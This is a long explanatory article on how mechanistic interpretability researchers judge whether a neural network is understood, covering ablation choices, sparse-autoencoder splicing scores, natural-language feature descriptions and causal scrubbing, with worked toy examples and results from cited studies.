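# Criteria for declaring a neural network's internals well understood

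## What a claim to understand a network has to specify

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. Researchers can read and change any number inside a network and rerun the calculation, but they still cannot explain most behaviours of most networks. They also disagree about what they would have to show to claim an explanation. They have proposed several tests of whether a network is well understood, and a network can pass one and fail another.

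### Weights, activations and parts

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Training adjusts the numbers the network multiplies by, called weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each input.

Most work in the field concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words, fragments of words, sometimes single digits) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

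$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, and $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the sum of several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns a weight to each token it can draw on, then adds a weighted mixture of information from their lists. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token's list at a time. It multiplies the list by a table of weights, applies a non-linear function such as setting negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second table. Roughly, heads move information between tokens and MLPs transform it in place. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the input plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. This lets researchers ask what one part contributes.

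The network converts its final list of numbers into a probability for every token that could come next. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ averaged over many tokens, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the correct token. For a single token, the loss is 0.11 if $p$ is 0.9 and 2.30 if $p$ is 0.1.

A neuron, which is a single number in a layer's activations, often stands for more than one thing. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for something in the input or in the computation. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. In a standard example, a small transformer given the repeating sequence A B C A B predicts C. One attention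 head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C contains information about the first B. A head in a later layer uses that information to find C and raises the probability of C as the next token.

### Three ways to take a part out

To learn whether a behaviour depends on a part of the network, researchers replace that part's activations and measure how the behaviour changes. This is called ablation. Common replacements are zero, the average activation over some set of inputs, and the activation from another input picked at random.

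A hypothetical network reads a subtraction problem and outputs only the sign of the answer. Only one activation, $h$, matters. It has a single weight of 1.1, and the network gives "−" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.1h})$. Of four test questions, three have negative answers, with $h = 2$, and one has a positive answer, with $h = -2$. The network gives the correct sign a probability of 0.90 on all four.

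| What replaces $h$ | Probability on "−" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 on three questions, 0.10 on the fourth | 0.11 |
| Zero | 0.50 on every question | 0.69 |
| The mean over the four questions, which is 1 | 0.75 on every question | 0.56 |
| The value from one of the four, drawn at random | 0.90 on three draws in four, 0.10 on the other | 0.93 |

So removing the same activation raises the loss on the same four questions by 0.58, 0.45 or 0.82, depending on what replaces it. Zero leaves this network undecided, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning; in another network it might never occur. The mean raises the loss less here because it preserves the information that most of these answers are negative. In general, mean and resample ablation remove only the information that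 varies across the chosen inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes this as an advantage because it lets an experimenter isolate one narrow task.

Resampling does the most damage because on three draws in eight it inserts the value for the wrong sign, and the network then gives a wrong answer with high confidence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains why the last two rows differ. Mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many separate replacements, and these are different quantities when there is a non-linear step between the activation and its effect.

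### Two definitions of understanding

The field's aims are mostly practical. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their mechanisms, predicting how they will act in new situations, improving training, and extracting knowledge that a model has and people lack. They argue that looking inside networks is necessary because networks often solve problems in ways nobody would guess. For example, one small transformer learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using a Fourier transform, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

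Their definition of understanding follows from those aims. Understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it, and they give accuracy a technical meaning. An explanation of a model, for instance one written as pseudocode, implies intermediate values $s_i$ at each layer $i$. The explanation is "explanatorily faithful" over a set of inputs to the extent that these values closely match the model's own activations $x_i$ on those inputs. They distinguish this from behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs.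 For example, a lookup table and a borrowing procedure can give the same answer to every subtraction of three-digit numbers, but at most one of them describes how a given network computes it.

Understanding a network by one definition does not guarantee understanding it by the other. An engineer who can suppress an unwanted behaviour by turning down a single known feature has some understanding in Sharkey and colleagues' sense but hardly any in the other. Conversely, a complete copy of the weights reproduces every activation exactly, but nobody would call it an explanation. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi need the word "grasp". They ask for explanations that compress, but add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original file.

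### The five blanks

Neither definition can be checked as it stands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't specify the model, the inputs or how close "closely" is, and they acknowledge that one interprets a network only at a given precision and under a given metric for precision. Sharkey and colleagues don't specify the practical goal or how reliably one must reach it. A checkable claim has to specify the object, the inputs, the measure, the threshold, and who or what does the understanding.

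A claim to understand a network may cover a whole model, one behaviour across many prompts, or one answer to one prompt. Barez and colleagues treat the last two as separate kinds of circuit research, and a circuit found for one prompt may not apply to another. A deployed assistant is a system that combines a model with a sampling procedure, often with tools and sometimes with other models, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that an explanation of the model may not explain the system.

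The inputs used in an experiment matter more than the wording of most claims suggests. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Overwriting activations with those from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Using activations from an Italian version of the sentence instead identifies the parts that deal with the language. Neither result supports claims about prompts outside the set tested. Sometimes researchers restrict the inputs for technical convenience. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) limits its arithmetic task to numbers that fit in one token, to keep the circuit for addition separate from whatever produces longer answers. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the resulting "arithmetic circuit" covers only sums with single-token numbers.

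The measure includes both the kind of ablation, as the toy network showed, and the quantity recorded afterward (loss, accuracy, or the gap between the scores of two candidate answers). *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews evidence that the outcome depends on the replacement value, the metric and the reference inputs, and describes these choices as often left implicit. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most studies in the area used ad hoc evaluations, which made progress hard to measure.

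Thresholds are probably the weakest of the five. Barez and colleagues propose a set of metrics for judging explanations but concede that the cut-offs may lack theoretical grounding and will need to be calibrated by experiment. The mathematics can't determine whether explaining 80% or 99% of a behaviour is enough, because that depends on the consequences of leaving the rest unexplained.

A claim to understand a network has to specify who understands it. Some authors do this in their definition of the field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), for example, describes the field as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms". Barez and colleagues propose testing human understanding by measuring how much more accurately people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it. But Sharkey and colleagues' definition does not strictly require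 a person, and the practical goal is also met if a program uses the knowledge to predict or control the network.

### "We understand how this model does subtraction"

This sentence could appear in a paper with either of two quite different meanings.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small transformers of about ten million weights on integer arithmetic and worked out the procedure they use. For subtraction, the model compares the digits in each column to determine whether it needs to borrow. It borrows if the top digit is smaller and not if it is larger. If the digits are equal, the borrow depends on the lower columns. The model then uses the resolved borrow to choose the sign of the answer and which set of digit differences to output.

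The researchers tested the circuit they had mapped by mean-ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the original accuracy remained. In a model that added and subtracted six-digit numbers, the circuit kept 0.89 of the accuracy on addition, but only about 0.5 on subtractions with positive answers and 0.37 on those with negative answers. The circuit lacked attention heads that compensate for one another, so removing any one of them alone had had almost no effect. When the researchers restored about ten of these heads, the fraction of accuracy kept on subtraction rose to at least 0.94.

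With the threshold at 0.9, the claim was false for the first map and true for the repaired one. A different ablation might make it false again. On a five-digit addition model, the mapped circuit kept 0.94 of accuracy under mean ablation but 0.62 under resampling. These results all come from single training runs, and Quirke and colleagues do not claim that they transfer to large models.

The other meaning suits someone who runs a large commercial model and wants fewer wrong answers. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports that when the first number is smaller than the second, large language models often get the magnitude right but omit the minus sign. Yet a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, can predict with near-perfect accuracy whether the result should be negative. A developer could use such a probe to flag answers that lack a minus sign when the activations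 indicate a negative result.

| | A claim about the algorithm | A claim about catching errors |
|---|---|---|
| Object | All of subtraction in one small model | One recurrent error in a large model |
| Inputs | Six-digit subtractions | Subtractions with answers of either sign |
| Measure | Share of accuracy left when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated | Share of missing minus signs caught, at a fixed rate of false alarms |
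| Threshold | 0.9, say | 0.99, say |
| Who understands | A person who can follow the procedure | The alarm program |

The alarm could pass its test while nobody knows how the model arrives at the magnitude. Sharkey and colleagues would arguably count this as understanding, but only just, because knowing that the sign is present in the activations is knowing little about the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would want to know the steps the model takes. Even the accuracy test in the left-hand column doesn't meet their standard by itself, because it compares only outputs. Quirke and colleagues came closer with a separate experiment, in which they switched only the deciding carry or borrow inside the network and saw the affected digit of the answer change accordingly.

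### Six candidate endpoints

An endpoint is a stated test and threshold which, once passed, would justify calling a network well understood. Six kinds have serious support:

- An explanation preserves enough of the network's performance when researchers put its values in place of the real activations, for example values from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features.
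- A hypothesis about the mechanism survives causal scrubbing, a test that resamples every activation the hypothesis says may change freely and checks whether the behaviour persists.
- A circuit for one behaviour is faithful, in that it does what the full network does on that behaviour, and complete, in that it leaves out no part that matters.
- Explanations of this kind exist for a large enough share of everything the network does.
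- Researchers can deduce the network's accuracy or loss from its weights, without measuring it on samples.
- Knowledge of the internals lets people predict the network's behaviour, edit it, or find hidden faults in an audit, which is the endpoint favoured by those who would rather work from particular tasks than reverse-engineer the whole.

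## The share of performance an explanation preserves

The reasoning behind this endpoint is that if a network predicts ordinary text about as well with an explanation's values in place of its own activations, whatever the explanation leaves out can't matter much for that text.

The endpoint also has practical advantages. It gives one number, and nobody has to list behaviours first or read any explanations. The calculation runs the network on the same sample of text three times, once intact, once with the explanation's values in place, and once with the activations ablated to set the bottom of the scale. The procedure is the same for a model of any size. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, ran it on GPT-4, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a closely related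 calculation at every layer of a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The test is also hard to pass by picking convenient examples, because the loss is averaged over every token in the sample.

### Training a sparse autoencoder and splicing it in

The explanations researchers test this way usually come from sparse autoencoders. These are based on the idea that a layer with a few thousand numbers may represent far more features than that, each as a direction, provided only a few are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions in language models.

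A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$, multiplies it by a table of weights, and sets negative results to zero. This yields a long list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, most of them zero. The decoder gives each feature a direction $d_i$ of length one and adds the active ones to a constant $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts both halves, over a large number of activations, to minimise

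$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises errors in the copy, the second penalises the use of features, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that feature activations come out too small. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single feature. If the true activation is 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the autoencoder minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, which gives $f = ½$, even though $f = 1$ would be a perfect copy. Gao and colleagues avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest feature activations.

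To splice the autoencoder in, researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, and let the remaining layers carry on from there. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the loss recovered as

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $L$ is the average cross-entropy loss and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its value under zero ablation. A score of 1 means the splice did no harm, and 0 means it did as much harm as zeroing. A negative score means the model would have done better with zeros than with the explanation.

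If a model has a clean loss of 2.00, a loss of 10.00 under zero ablation and a spliced loss of 2.16, the splice adds 0.16 out of a possible 8.00, so the loss recovered is 98%. If the baseline is instead mean ablation, with a loss of 4.00, the same 0.16 is out of a possible 2.00, and the loss recovered is 92%, even though the model and autoencoder haven't changed. A threshold of 95% would therefore be meaningful only if people also agreed on the baseline.

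The score also needs to be reported with $k$, the number of features active at once. Raising $k$ makes it easier to copy the activation accurately, and Gao and colleagues note that copying becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of values in the activation.

### How 98.2% and 10% can both be true

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on the zero-ablation measure, but GPT-4's loss with the autoencoder spliced in only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

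The two figures measure the same damage on different scales. Later layers get all their information about the text from the residual stream, so zeroing it leaves them with none. The gap between the clean loss and the zero-ablation loss therefore covers nearly everything the network has learned, including facts like which words are common, which it learns very early in training and with little compute. After that, each reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. In the worked example, a model trained with a tenth of the compute might well reach a loss of 2.16. The splice's loss of 2% of the gap would then be equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute.

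Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so much that even a very poor explanation can score well by comparison. The compute figure is also the better measure for this endpoint. People train large models for what the last stretch of compute adds, and an explanation that misses most of that has arguably missed what distinguishes the model from one trained with less compute. But the measure requires a series of comparable models from which to estimate the equivalent compute, and two models with the same average loss can fail at different things. Gao and colleagues also used passages of only 64 tokens, which they concede may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

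### Results from 2025 and 2026

Results on a much smaller model are similar. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used Pythia 160M, whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. With one sparse autoencoder spliced into the residual stream, the model's loss was close to that of a copy that had seen 10% of the training data. They also tried a transcoder, a related tool that predicts an MLP's output from its input and so replaces the MLP's computation as well as its result. With the transcoder, the loss was close to that of a copy that had seen 25% of the data. For copies of one model at different stages of training, the share of data is nearly the same as the share of compute.

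Researchers still use zero ablation as the baseline. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) built a compact autoencoder for Qwen2.5-3B with 293 times fewer learned decoder values than a standard one. Its loss recovered was 84% of the standard one's. If the standard autoencoder recovered 98%, as in the worked example, the compact one would recover about 82%. The spliced loss would then be 3.41 instead of 2.16, and the added loss would be almost nine times as large.

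Some researchers report the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the copy captures. It takes less computation because it doesn't require running the rest of the model, but it can be a poor guide to performance. He and colleagues found that their autoencoders for Qwen3-1.7B explained a substantial share of the variance almost everywhere, but the share of performance they recovered fell markedly around layers 2 to 4 and rose again in deeper layers. It was also generally lower for attention outputs than for the residual stream or MLP outputs. Allowing more active features barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the performance recovered.

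Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, identify one reason the variance explained can mislead. Many models produce a few enormous activation values, and as a result a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of all the variance. An autoencoder copies that direction almost perfectly and gets the credit. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

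$$\text{unexplained share outside it} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w_1}$$

The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the damage from splicing in the autoencoders by up to 44% in the models most affected. Some of the damage in earlier experiments therefore probably came from how the autoencoders were trained, and a better training method can prevent it.

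These experiments replace activations at one place at a time, whereas the endpoint is a claim about a whole network. He and colleagues have autoencoders for every layer of two models but report results for each layer separately. Paulo and Belrose rewrote only one MLP because they expected that rewriting all of them together would leave the model "completely unusable", though they didn't report a measurement. Their pessimism is reasonable, because each autoencoder after the first would receive activations that earlier splices had already distorted, unlike those it trained on. If each replacement cut the equivalent training data to a quarter, and the cuts multiplied, replacing all twelve MLPs in Pythia 160M would leave it performing like a model trained on one part in 17 million of the original data. Real errors might overlap or partly cancel, so this isn't a forecast, but it illustrates how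 quickly a loss that seems tolerable at one layer could become intolerable across a network.

### What a nonzero error means

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks approximation error was the wrong way to judge them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team writes that zero error would be wonderful but is highly unrealistic, and asks, "what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" The team had found designs that reduced the error at a given number of active features, but it could not say how small the error had to be, or what a researcher could do with an autoencoder at one level of error that was impossible at another. It now wants ambitious reverse-engineering judged by results on practical tasks instead.

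Any part of the error that is noise would not need explaining, and Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that the activations contain unstructured noise. With 128 active features, the curve fitted to their results implies that about 18% of the variance in GPT-4's activations would stay unexplained however many features the autoencoder had in total. But the DeepMind team observes that larger autoencoders pick up new concepts that were previously in the error, so the error is not all noise. The team thinks networks contain some understandable structure along with a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance.

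If that view is right, an explanation could score 98% and still omit the heuristics that decide an unusual case. The average loss wouldn't reveal the omission, because an explanation that adds 0.16 to the loss on every token gets the same score as one that adds 16 on one token in a hundred and nothing on the rest. The second explanation fails completely on rare tokens, which might be the ones an auditor cares about.

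Gao and colleagues' compute measure, which predates the objection, partly answers it by expressing the error in terms of training compute. For example, if models trained with a tenth of the compute can't write working code, an explanation that only preserves that level of performance has probably not captured how the full model writes code. The measure still doesn't show what anyone could do with the explanation. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues instead that the payoff of the most important breakthroughs is nearly impossible to identify in advance. This argument supports ambitious reverse-engineering, which the team does not rule out, but it does little to justify using the error to measure progress.

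The objection seems right about intermediate scores, but it is a weaker argument against using the measure to reject claims. If substituting an explanation for a model's internals reduces its performance to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute, the explanation has left out something that matters, even if nobody can yet say what.

### Predicting activations from written descriptions

An explanation could preserve all of a network's performance and still not make the network understandable, just as a complete copy of the weights would not. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature at a time could give every possible activation its own feature. It would reproduce the activations perfectly without explaining them. Actual autoencoders are far from this extreme, but they acknowledge that many activations of their GPT-4 features don't yet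 fit a single clear meaning. Delisle and Tan compared autoencoders for GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points. Of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage in one autoencoder, an average of 47 had no close match in another.

Researchers usually describe a feature's meaning in words. Cunningham and colleagues automated this by having a language model write a description based on passages where the feature is active. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one layer of their model scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The highest-scoring feature responded to the number 5 but also, more weakly, to personal names.

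A high score of this kind can still be misleading. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every instance of "stop" scores well because it includes all the cases where the feature is active, but it also includes many where the feature is inactive.

Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter test that evaluates the feature descriptions and the decoder together. Researchers predict every feature's activation from its description, pass the predictions through the decoder, splice the result into the model and measure the loss. The loss shows how well the model works when it can use only what the descriptions contain. Gao and colleagues tried the test on GPT-2 with simple descriptions, which were short patterns of tokens with wildcards. These explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens did, but that is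 a weak baseline.

Paulo and Belrose ran the test with descriptions in English. Their transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. For each of 10,000 passages, a second language model, Llama 3 8B, read every description and rated from zero to ten how active that feature should be on the last token. The researchers then rescaled the ratings so that each feature's predicted values had roughly the same spread as its real ones, kept the 32 largest, and spliced the result into Pythia 160M.

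| What stands in for the original activations | Stage of training with about the same loss |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the residual stream | 10% of the data |
| Transcoder in place of one MLP | 25% of the data |
| The same transcoder, with its features predicted from descriptions | 10–15% of the data |
| Zeros in place of the MLP's output | About the same as the row above |

The descriptions did about as well as deleting the MLP, which puts the loss recovered near zero. The zero baseline is harder to beat here than it was for GPT-4, because zeroing one MLP leaves everything else in the residual stream intact and the model still works to some extent. When the researchers used descriptions for only a random subset of the features and left the rest at their true values, the model did worse than with zeros.

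This is mostly because almost all of the 32,768 features are inactive on any given token. A predictor that rules out 99% of the inactive features still raises about 330 false alarms, ten times the number of features that are active. Paulo and Belrose's predictor ruled out about 80%, which means about 6,500 false alarms per token. The rescaling removes most of these, but also many correct predictions.

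Written descriptions might do better than this result suggests, because these were only one sentence long and the predictor was small by current standards. When Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions with more accurate information about how often each feature was active, the model did beat the zero baseline. But the test lacks one of the endpoint's main attractions, which is that it takes little computation. The 10,000 passages required 327 million separate predictions for one layer of a very small model.

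A newer method trains the describer directly for reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a pair of language models at Anthropic. One turns an activation into a passage of English, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the passage alone, and both are trained to make the match as close as possible. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's version explained 75% of the variance, and a replication on a Qwen model, trained on a fifth as much data, explained 70%.

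These scores are far better than the 2025 result would suggest, but the task is easier. Paulo and Belrose wrote one description per feature and used it to predict activations on text that wasn't used to write the description. A natural language autoencoder writes a new description for each activation from the activation itself, so the description doesn't predict what happens on the next input. The scores are also shares of variance, not of performance, so they have the weaknesses that Delisle and Tan describe.

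*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the further objection that a passage of text may contain enough to pick out an activation without describing what the network is computing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give an extreme case in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. The describer could repeat the text the model had been reading, and the second model could produce a similar activation from it.

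Better reconstruction does not always go with more useful descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing found the same for the first 100 steps of training on Qwen3-8B, when scores rose on every evaluation they tracked. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing when a book was written or which technique the model might be using on a maths problem. The descriptions also often contained false claims. Extra training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made them substantially more accurate, but it needed a separate language model to judge the claims because the reconstruction score had not been enough to keep them true.

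## Testing a hypothesis by resampling activations

Another criterion concerns what an explanation leaves out. Suppose someone claims that one part of a network matters only because it detects whether a number is negative. Then the part's activation on one negative number should work as well as its activation on any other, and the activations of parts the explanation omits shouldn't matter. By this criterion, an explanation is credible only if researchers can make all the changes it permits at once without harming the network's behaviour.

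The best-known test of this kind comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts by Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group. Its main attraction is that the procedure derives every permitted swap of activations from a precisely written hypothesis, so researchers don't choose the ablations themselves. It also tests claims about what information a part of the network processes. Ordinary ablations can show that a part is important but are poorly suited to showing this, as Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft of the same work.

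All the swaps use activations from other real inputs. Redwood Research argues that calling a part irrelevant means that its activations carry no information the task needs, not that the network would work without it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a network with a backup module that takes over whenever the main one is silent. If researchers set the main module's activation to its mean, which happens to be zero, the backup takes over, performance hardly changes, and the main module looks irrelevant. If they use an activation from another input instead, the backup stays off, the wrong information goes through, and performance drops.

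### From a hypothesis to a score

A hypothesis consists of two graphs and a mapping between them. The graph $G$ represents the network's computation, with a node for each step and an arrow wherever one step's result feeds into another. Researchers may redraw $G$ in any way that leaves the output unchanged on every input, for example by splitting a layer into its heads. The graph $I$ is the interpretation, and its nodes compute things a person can name, such as whether the first number is greater than 3. The mapping $c$ assigns each node of $I$ to a different node of $G$, and every arrow in $I$ must have a counterpart in $G$. Any node of $G$ that no node of $I$ maps to is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

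The mapping implies only that if two inputs give the interpretation's node the same value, they are interchangeable at the matching node of the network. It doesn't specify which activation stands for "greater than 3". This requirement is weaker than that of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who compare the intermediate values themselves.

The procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and note its correct answer.
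2. For each node that feeds into the output and has a partner in the interpretation, draw a new input at random from those that give the partner the same value as the reference does.
3. For all the other nodes that feed into the output, draw one input with no restriction and use their activations on it.
4. Treat each input drawn in step 2 as the reference for its own node, and repeat steps 2 and 3 one level further back, until nothing remains to break down.
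5. Compute the output from the activations assembled in this way, and record the loss against the correct answer from step 1.

The average over many reference inputs is the scrubbed loss. In the parenthesis study below, Redwood Research converted it into loss recovered with the formula used for autoencoders, but with a different baseline:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

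$L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the network's loss when researchers score its answers against the correct answers to other, randomly chosen inputs. It is higher than the loss from guessing according to how common each answer is, because the network still gives high probability to answers that are now wrong. Redwood Research warns that the score can exceed 100% and isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

### A three-digit example

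A hypothetical network reads three digits, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if the first or the second is 1. It always gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Part A detects the first digit, part B detects the second, and part C detects the third. Part D receives all three results but does not use C's. The dataset contains each of the eight possible inputs once.

The correct hypothesis is that A represents the first digit, B represents the second, D represents whether either is 1, and C is irrelevant. Suppose the reference input is 0 1 1, for which the correct answer is "yes". For D, the procedure draws another input whose answer is "yes", say 1 0 0. For A, it draws an input with the same first digit as 1 0 0, say 1 1 0. For B, it draws one with the same second digit as 1 0 0, say 0 0 1. For C, it can draw any input, say 0 1 0. D now receives a 1 from A and a 0 from B, so the network correctly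 outputs "yes", even though the activations of A, B and C came from three different inputs, none of which was the reference.

Repeating this for every possible draw gives the scrubbed loss. The table compares four hypotheses about the same network.

| Hypothesis | Wrong answers after scrubbing | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A represents the first digit, B the second, and C is irrelevant | None | 0.11 | 100% |
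| A represents the first digit, and B and C are irrelevant | 1 in 4 | 0.65 | 33% |
| A represents the second digit, B the first, and C is irrelevant | 3 in 8 | 0.93 | 0% |
| The network as a whole works out whether either digit is 1 | None | 0.11 | 100% |

The hypothesis about the network as a whole is true but explains nothing, yet it gets a perfect score because it permits no swaps inside the network. A 95% threshold therefore means little unless the claim also specifies how detailed the hypothesis must be.

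The score also depends on the dataset. If the first two digits of every input were equal, the hypothesis that mixes up A and B would score 100%, because any input that matched on one digit would match on the other.

### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research first applied the method to a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer, trained to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model classified 99.99% of the study's random strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003, compared with a shuffled loss of 4.30.

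A balanced string passes two checks. It has as many opening as closing parentheses, and, counting from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Chan and colleagues had already examined the model by other means and thought that heads 1.0 and 2.0 (the first digit is the layer, counting from zero) carried the result of the first check and head 2.1 carried the result of the second. They report how the hypothesis scored as they made it more accurate and then more detailed.

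| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count, and head 2.1 the running check | 88% |
| The same, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string opens with "(" | 93% |
| The 93% version, plus where 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% |
| The 93% version, plus where 2.1 gets its information | 77% |
| The 77% version, with a correction for how head 0.0 spreads its attention | 84% |
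| Everything together | 72% |

The score fell to 77% when the researchers specified head 2.1's input position by position. The procedure then drew a separate input for each of up to 40 positions, and a single bad swap could flip the answer because a sign of imbalance at any one position is enough to make the model answer "unbalanced". This sensitivity revealed that head 0.0, which computes the share of opening parentheses from each position to the end, also gives some weight to earlier positions. The researchers had assumed that it ignores them, and correcting this raised the score to 84%. The test of the final hypothesis combined activations from as many as 51 inputs in a single run.

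Other results suggest that the score is rather poor at distinguishing good hypotheses from flawed ones. The first hypothesis left out the check on the opening parenthesis and still recovered 88%. Chan and colleagues concede that this result alone would not have revealed the omission. They also ran a control in which head 0.0's contribution to heads 1.0 and 2.0 came from a random input. If the account of head 0.0 was right, this should have destroyed the information needed for the count, but the score fell only from 88% to 84%.

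The scale also gives high scores to poor predictions. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a rule that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57, or 87% recovered. The complete hypothesis had a loss of 1.22, or 72% recovered. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the swaps leave the network as confident as before, so each error adds a lot to the loss. The scrubbed network still classified 82% of strings correctly, against 74% for calling every string unbalanced. But a score of 72% does not mean that researchers understood about three-quarters of the model.

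### Induction in a small language model

The second study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), tested the standard account of induction, the two-head circuit described earlier for continuing a repeated sequence. It used a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. The researchers tested the model on web text cut off at tokens after which induction tends to help.

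An attention head computes a query at the current token and a key at each token it can draw on. The weight it assigns to each token depends on how well the query matches that token's key. The information it copies is called the value. In the standard account, the later head, called the induction head, has a query that depends only on the current token, a key that depends only on the earlier, first-layer head, and a value that depends only on the token being copied.

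The model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213, the baseline for this test, when the researchers replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on other text. Scrubbing everything the account omits from the value recovered 90% of the difference between these two losses. Doing the same for the key recovered 79%, and for the query 51%. Scrubbing all three together recovered 35%.

The researchers then looked for what they had scrubbed away.

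| Change to the hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| None (the standard account) | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys also draw on the token before those | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads stay intact in the queries and keys | 91% |
| Three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token, and the keys go back to the 76% version | 86% |

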